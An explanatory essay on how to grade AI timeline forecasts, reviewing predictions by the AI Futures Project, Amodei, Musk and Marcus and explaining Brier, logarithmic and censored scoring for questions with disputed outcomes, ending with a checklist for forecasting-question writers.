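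The title of AI 2027 is easy to misread as a median forecast. A note added since publication says that 2027 was the forecasters' single most likely year when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 25 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 45 percent later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50 percent. If AGI arrived in 2029, it would match the median even though the scenario's title would look wrong.

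News reports blurred this in January 2026, when the forecasters published later dates. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which follows a Guardian article, says that they had moved their forecast for fully automated programming from 2027 to the early 2030s. The early 2030s was Eli Lifland's median, while Kokotajlo's was 2029. In April, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. Because he has given several dates, a fair verdict on his forecasting should say which one it uses.

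Grading by outsiders has problems too, such as judging a forecast before its deadline. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that AI revenue would reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, called this his clearest miss because the best figure was $60 billion, but a reader pointed out that it wasn't yet April. A later assessment, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), is more careful. It rates three of his major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and it states what evidence would reverse each verdict.

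### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest's 2025 survey avoided many of these difficulties by asking 421 people to forecast numbers that would be published by the end of the year. Epoch AI reports the following results.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
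| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey question understated the starting point. The survey gave a figure of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Someone who expected revenue to triple would have answered $14 billion from the survey's figure and $19 billion from the true one. Both answers are far too low, because revenue grew almost fivefold.

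Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. It removed a fourth category, persuasion, so that question had no answer. The average Brier score for the other three is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent every time, though three questions are too few to show much. The forecasts were about OpenAI's judgement of its own products, and some respondents expected it to understate the risks.

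People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it later, so a single year of accurate benchmark predictions is little help in deciding whose long-range dates to believe. The 2026 survey will not have final results until the year is over.

### Amodei and "as early as 2026"

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", but might take much longer. He was unusually specific about what he meant by powerful AI. These are its properties, with how each stands in December 2026:

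- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so that it can, for example, prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but no novel by an AI has comparable standing, and nobody has shown this level across most fields.
- It can use whatever a person working remotely can, including video, a mouse and the internet. This is largely true, though GPT-6 Astra failed more than a quarter of the computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0.
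- It works alone for hours, days or weeks, as a good employee would. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents worked for days, but staff redirected them along the way.
- It can operate existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. AI can do this in some cases, and Amodei didn't say how well it must do so.
- Its developer can run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Outsiders can't check this. OpenAI used about 10,000 copies for Navier–Stokes.
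- The copies can work separately or together. The Navier–Stokes agents did both.

Powerful AI in this sense has probably not arrived, mainly because the definition requires breadth and weeks of independent work. That doesn't make Amodei wrong, because he said only that it "could" happen. His wording is compatible with a private probability of 10 percent, which would give a Brier score of 0.01, and with one of 60 percent, which would give 0.36. "As early as" is similarly loose, because it gives the earliest plausible date but no latest one.

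Anthropic made a stronger claim in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, a window that closes within months. "Expect" suggests a probability of at least 50 percent. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, proposes a more precise test for it, and puts the chance at about 6 percent. If the prediction turns out wrong, Redwood's Brier score will be 0.004 and Anthropic's at least 0.25. If it turns out right, Redwood's will be 0.88.

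Newer forecasts use the same cautious wording. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reports that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", a claim that will remain true even if none arrives in 2027.

### Musk and "probably"

In March 2024 Elon Musk wrote on X that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human by the following year. This forecast can be scored roughly, because "probably" means more than 50 percent. If it failed, its Brier score is between 0.25 and 1.

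Musk's forecast for 2025 was wrong if by "smarter" he meant more intelligent in general, since GPT-5 still lacked the long-term memory that nearly everyone has. He presumably meant more than skill at a single task, because chess programs have played better than any human for decades.

At Davos in January 2026 he said that such AI might arrive by the end of the year, and would arrive no later than 2027. Because he said only "might" about 2026, the forecast can't be proved wrong until the end of 2027.

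On 22 November 2026, two days after Levent Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, Musk wrote on X, "Undeniable superintelligence has arrived. Welcome to the singularity." El Cronista (2026) notes that he named no model and gave no evidence in the post, though he had called the proof a feat of superintelligence the day before.

Forecasters are unreliable judges of their own forecasts because they want to have been right and can choose the moment and the evidence. If Musk's word settled the matter, his January forecast would have come true five weeks before its deadline. He also runs an AI company, although in this case he was praising a proof that a rival's model had helped to find. The proof is strong evidence of ability in mathematics, but a forecast that AI will be smarter than any human has to be judged on evidence from other fields too.

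Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disputed the claim within hours. According to NDTV (2026), he said that no car can yet drive itself everywhere despite billions of hours of training data, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that robots can't come close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. Other users replied that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers.

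Both replies have some merit. Learning to drive in 20 hours depends on earlier years of seeing and moving, and a car that works well in some cities is a real achievement even if it can't drive everywhere. LeCun's point about robots is stronger. Ege Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), expects AI-controlled robots only to fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year. But neither example rules out superintelligence if the term refers to thinking rather than physical skill.

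LeCun's standard predates the proof. His 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, had already compared AI with teenagers learning to drive. But he has argued for years that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, so he is also judging his own forecast, and neither man should be the judge.

### Marcus's lists

Gary Marcus publishes predictions every year, and he sorted those for 2025 by confidence, which is less exact than giving probabilities but much better than saying something "could" happen. With high confidence, he predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2025, that no system would complete more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage by the end of that year, and that people would hype AI agents that were far from reliable.

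Marcus was right about AGI by his own definition, which requires roughly human reliability. His forecast about the ten tasks was probably right as well, but nobody seems to have tested one system on all of them. His forecast about agents has to be judged more loosely, since he didn't define "far from reliable". *AI 2027*, a scenario he dismissed as fiction, contains nearly the same forecast. It describes the agents of 2025 as impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, which the AI Futures Project graded as broadly accurate. The success of this forecast therefore doesn't help to decide between Marcus's scepticism and the scenario's optimism.

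Marcus wrote, with medium confidence, that 2025 could well be the year when the valuations of major AI companies began to fall. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion in April to $500 billion in October. Because he wrote "could well", the forecast can't simply be scored as wrong, and the same is true of Amodei's "could". But a reader who sold shares because of Marcus's forecast would have missed the gains.

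Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that humanoid robots for the home would be mostly demonstrations in 2026. As of December 2026, with a year left, the AGI forecast still holds by his definition, though Musk and Forrester would disagree.

Someone who predicts every year that something won't happen will be right until the year it does. If a sceptic gives AGI a 5 percent chance every year and it arrives in the tenth, the average Brier score over the ten years is 0.09. That looks excellent, even though the sceptic gave no warning in the year AGI arrived.

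## How to score a forecast whose outcome is disputed

When people dispute a forecast's outcome, a scorer can still learn a lot by splitting the forecast into parts and scoring it under each interpretation.

### Splitting the question

Suppose Anna and Ben each give a 12 percent chance that, by the end of 2030, the accountants' professional body will accept that AI can do an accountant's work. For that to happen, the capability has to exist, a company has to claim it, and the accountants have to accept the claim in time. Anna gives the capability a probability of 0.6. If it exists, she gives a claim 0.8, and if a company makes the claim, she gives acceptance by the deadline 0.25:

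0.6 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.12

Anna expects the capability but doubts that the label will be accepted. Even if she were certain of the capability, her forecast of acceptance would rise to only 20 percent.

Ben gets the same answer from different beliefs. He gives the capability a probability of only 0.2 but thinks the accountants would accept a true claim with probability 0.75, and 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.75 is 0.12. Now suppose the capability arrives and a company claims it, but the accountants have not accepted the claim by the deadline.

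| Question | Anna | Ben | Outcome | Anna's Brier score | Ben's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.60 | 0.20 | Yes | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Claim, if capable | 0.80 | 0.80 | Yes | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Acceptance, if claimed | 0.25 | 0.75 | No | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Accepted success | 0.12 | 0.12 | No | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The combined forecasts get the same excellent score, although Ben was wrong about both the technology and the accountants. If the capability had not arrived, the two conditional questions would have had no score. Metaculus likewise annuls its conditional questions when the condition fails.

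The calculation leaves out the chance that the accountants accept a false claim. Suppose Anna thinks that, without the capability, there is a 30 percent chance that a company claims it anyway, and a 5 percent chance that the accountants believe such a claim. That adds 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.006, to her forecast. False claims matter more if the question is only whether a company will make a claim. Anna gives a true claim a probability of 0.48 and a false one 0.12, so false claims account for a fifth of her forecast on that question.

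### Scoring each reading

Splitting doesn't help when the dispute is about a single part, such as whether a company has made a claim. Polymarket's contract on OpenAI and AGI resolves Yes if the company "or an official representative" announces by the end of 2026 that it has created AGI. According to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026), the price was 12 percent on 3 June. The contract's rules make official information the primary source and also allow a consensus of credible reporting, but don't specify which prevails if they conflict.

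Suppose a forecaster gave the contract 14 percent. If Greg Brockman's remarks at the launch of GPT-6 Astra count as an announcement, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.7396. If they don't, and OpenAI announces nothing clearer by the deadline, the score is 0.0196. A scorer who can't settle the dispute should publish both scores.

A scorer who wants a single number can weight the readings. The table compares the 14 percent forecast with a rival forecast of 40 percent.

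| Treatment of the dispute | Score for 14% | Score for 40% |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 10 percent weight on Yes | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 30 percent weight on Yes | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 50 percent weight on Yes | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Yes | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Annulled | None | None |

The two forecasts tie when Yes has a weight of 27 percent, halfway between them. People who disagree about the exact weight will still agree about who did better if their weights fall on the same side of 27 percent. But anyone who picks the weight after seeing the forecasts can pick the winner, so the scorer should set it beforehand. Weighted scores also look worse than ordinary ones. With a weight of 30 percent, the best possible score is 0.21, which comes from a forecast of 30 percent.

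*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) describes a correction for cases where a true answer exists but judges sometimes record the wrong one. Suppose judges miss 20 percent of real successes and wrongly accept 10 percent of failures. The corrected score for the 14 percent forecast is 0.945 if they record Yes and −0.083 if they record No. If the event happened, they record Yes 80 percent of the time, so the average score is 0.8 × 0.945 − 0.2 × 0.083, or 0.74. If it didn't happen, the average is 0.02. Both averages match the scores the forecast would get if the judges made no errors.

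This correction requires knowing how often the judges are wrong, and nobody has a record of that for judgements about AGI. If the dispute is over what AGI means, there may be no true answer to check their judgements against.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule, so forecasters again do best on average by stating what they believe. If *q* is the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, then:

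Logarithmic score = −ln(*q*)

Lower scores are better in this form. A 14 percent forecast scores 1.97 if the answer is Yes and 0.15 if it is No. Metaculus leaves out the minus sign, so higher scores are better there.

The Brier score can't exceed 1, but the logarithmic score has no upper limit. Moving from 99 to 99.9 percent lowers a forecaster's logarithmic penalty by only 0.009 if she is right, but raises it by 2.3 if she is wrong. The same move raises the Brier penalty for being wrong by only 0.02. Metaculus prefers the logarithmic score because it wants good forecasts of rare, important events, for which the difference between 1 percent and 0.1 percent matters. It keeps the penalties finite by not accepting yes-or-no forecasts below 0.1 percent or above 99.9 percent.

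The logarithmic score also suits questions split into parts, because the scores for the parts add up. Anna gave 0.6 to the capability, 0.8 to the claim and 0.75 to the accountants not accepting it in time. Her scores of 0.51, 0.22 and 0.29 add up to 1.02, which is the score for the probability of 0.36 that she gave to these events together. Ben gave them 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.04. What happened therefore favours Anna's beliefs over Ben's by nine to one. Scoring only their identical forecasts of 12 percent would not have shown this difference.

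The drawback is that one wrong verdict can ruin a confident forecaster's record. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that when some recorded outcomes are wrong, forecasters can get a better logarithmic score by avoiding extreme probabilities than by reporting their true beliefs. If judges get 5 percent of questions wrong in each direction, a forecaster who is 99 percent sure of Yes should expect a Yes verdict only about 94 percent of the time, and gets the best expected score by forecasting 94 percent. Polymarket has repeatedly resolved questions in ways that were mistaken or controversial.

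### Dates that have not arrived

The latest AI Impacts survey put the median date for HLMI at 2042. Nothing that happens in 2026 can refute that median, not even the arrival of HLMI, because it puts half of the probability before 2042 without specifying how that half is spread over the years. But a forecaster who also gave a probability that HLMI would arrive before 2027 can be scored on it as soon as 2026 ends.

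Medical researchers have a similar problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, because they know only that these patients survived at least until then. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023) describes such data as right-censored. Researchers can't treat the end of the study as the date of death, and several popular ways of scoring survival forecasts are not proper.

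The logarithmic score can handle censored dates. If the event has happened, the score depends on the probability the forecaster gave to that date. If it has not happened by a cut-off *c*, and *F*(*c*) is the probability she gave to its happening by then, the score is:

−ln(1 − *F*(*c*))

*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) describes censoring the forecast in the same way as the outcome. The scorer merges all dates after the cut-off into a single result, "not yet", and scores the probability the forecaster gave to it. Metaculus does much the same when a date falls outside the question's range.

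The table shows three invented forecasts for AGI. The last two columns give each forecast's logarithmic score, first if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, then if it arrived during that year.

| Median | Chance before 2027 | Chance during 2026 | Not yet | Arrived in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 40% | 20% | 0.51 | 1.61 |
| 2042 | 10% | 2% | 0.11 | 3.91 |
| 2200 | 10% | 2% | 0.11 | 3.91 |

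The forecasts with medians of 2042 and 2200 get the same score because they differ only about future years. If AGI has not arrived, the evidence favours both over the 2029 forecast by 0.9 to 0.6, or 1.5 to 1. If it arrived in 2026, the evidence favours the 2029 forecast by 10 to 1. Someone who thinks GPT-6 Astra was AGI will use the last column, and someone who doesn't will use the one before it. The dispute therefore matters much more to the forecasters who expected a later date.

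A 10 percent probability is realistic for a forecast with a late median. Aguilera Briones reports that the 2023 survey of AI researchers had a median of 2047 but gave a 10 percent chance by 2027.

The method works only if, given what the forecaster already knew, the reason for stopping is unrelated to how close the event is. Stopping on a fixed calendar date meets this condition. The method fails if a panel breaks up because a system has come so close to AGI that the members can't agree on whether it qualifies.

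Dropping questions that are still open would also be a mistake. In 2026, a question about whether something will happen before 2030 can only have resolved as Yes, unless the event has become impossible. A scorer who counts only resolved questions will therefore favour people who predicted that everything would happen soon. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one widely used data set had this flaw.

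### What annulment hides

Annulling a disputed question avoids a doubtful ruling but removes evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten AI milestones a 20 percent chance. AI clearly reaches two and clearly misses five, and people dispute the other three. If the scorer annuls those three, her average Brier score is 0.21, better than the 0.25 she would get by always answering 50 percent. If all three were scored as successes, her average would be 0.34, which is worse than 0.25. If all three were scored as failures, it would be 0.16.

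People seldom argue about whether AI has reached a milestone when it is nowhere near. Annulling disputed questions therefore tends to remove the cases in which AI came close or succeeded by some definitions, and these are often the most informative. A scorer who annuls questions should publish how many were annulled, and the best and worst scores the forecaster could have had if those questions had counted.

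Annulment can also distort forecasts. A leak could prove that the answer to "Has any company secretly built AGI?" is Yes, but hardly anything could prove that it is No, so the realistic outcomes are Yes and annulment. If the question resolved Yes, a forecaster who thinks the chance is 10 percent would get a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.81 for saying so, and almost 0 for saying 99 percent. If the question can't resolve No, she has an incentive to say 99 percent. Metaculus warns against such questions for this reason.

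Gil points out that forecasters have less incentive to work on a question if they expect the platform to invalidate it.

### The wording or the intention

Metaculus resolves questions by their written text whenever it can, which protects forecasters who read the rules closely. *Systematizing Epistemics* compares such rules to a speed limit, which a camera can enforce, whereas a ban on "unsafe" driving requires judgement.

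The drawback of scoring a question strictly by its text is that the text may no longer measure what people wanted to know. The same post gives the example of a question about how many people caught COVID-19 in early 2020, which could end up measuring how quickly countries introduced tests. Similarly, the Metaculus question on weakly general AI may reward people who foresaw that nobody would test the best models on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

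Judging by intention avoids such results, but forecasters then have to predict how the judge will rule. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5 percent chance that OpenAI will plainly announce AGI and a 30 percent chance that its executives will make only ambiguous remarks. If she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the judge would count the remarks as an announcement, her forecast is 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 14 percent. If she knew the judge would count them, it would be 35 percent, and if she knew the judge wouldn't, 5 percent, even though her view of OpenAI would be the same.

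A question writer's intention is also easy to reinterpret once the result is known. A judge in 2026 who asks what the writer meant by "AGI" in 2020 may unconsciously apply the term's 2026 meaning.

*Systematizing Epistemics* proposes a sensible compromise in which intention decides the answer only when the wording is ambiguous. One reader replied that people disagree about which wording is clear. Question writers can reduce this problem by adding a sentence about the question's purpose. For an old forecast without such a sentence, it is usually fairest to report the score under both readings.

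### Judges and amendments

Forecasters who grade themselves can settle every dispute in their own favour. The forecaster with ten milestones could give herself 0.16 where a hostile grader would give her 0.34. The AI Futures Project chose the less flattering average when it graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, but readers can't count on everyone to do that. It is better to have two people with no stake in the result judge each forecast separately, without knowing who made it, and publish any disagreement.

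Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Metaculus now tells question writers not to give themselves or other users authority over the resolution, but its 2020 question on weakly general AI gives its author a vote.

Amendments can be unfair even when they improve a question. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance that AI will be able to do most jobs by 2030, on a question that covers only office work. In 2029 the platform adds manual work, for which she would have said 20 percent. If AI can do the office jobs but not the manual ones, the amendment worsens her score from 0.16 to 0.36. Metaculus therefore prefers to clarify a question soon after it opens, or to add detail that doesn't substantially change its meaning. If the meaning has to change, it is better to leave the old question as it is and open a new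 one.

### Comparison with a baseline

A low Brier score may mean only that the questions were easy. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who always predicts the true base rate *b* gets an average score of *b*(1 − *b*). That is 0.25 for events that happen half the time, but 0.0475 for events that happen 5 percent of the time.

Suppose a forecaster averages a Brier score of 0.04 on twenty milestones, of which AI reached one. Her score is 84 percent lower than that of someone who always said 50 percent, but only 16 percent lower than that of someone who always said 5 percent. The 5 percent baseline is harder to beat and more informative, provided the scorer chose it in advance, for example from the record of similar milestones. A baseline chosen afterwards benefits from hindsight.

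Metaculus acknowledges that its flat baseline is easy to beat, and it also compares forecasters with others who answered the same question. This comparison adjusts for the question's difficulty but not for a wrong ruling on the outcome, which still lowers the ranking of forecasters who were right.

### A checklist for question writers

A question about AI is more likely to survive changes in what "AGI" means if its author does the following:

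- **Choose the event.** Ask separately about the capability, the claim and its acceptance.
- **Define the terms in the text.** State the tasks, the human comparison group and the required score, and say that later changes in usage don't matter.
- **State the purpose** in one sentence, for judges to use if the wording is ambiguous.
- **Fix the test conditions**, including the model version, the harness and how much human help it may have.
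- **Name the source and a replacement**, and say which prevails if sources conflict.
- **Name judges with no stake in the answer**, and say who replaces them.
- **Check that both Yes and No are possible**, and that someone can establish either without much work. Metaculus generally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve.
- **Set the rules for amendment, annulment and scoring**, including the baseline, before anyone forecasts.
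- **Try some borderline cases.** Ask two people to resolve the question for a model that can do every office job but has no body, and for an executive who says "I personally think this is AGI". If their answers differ, rewrite the question.
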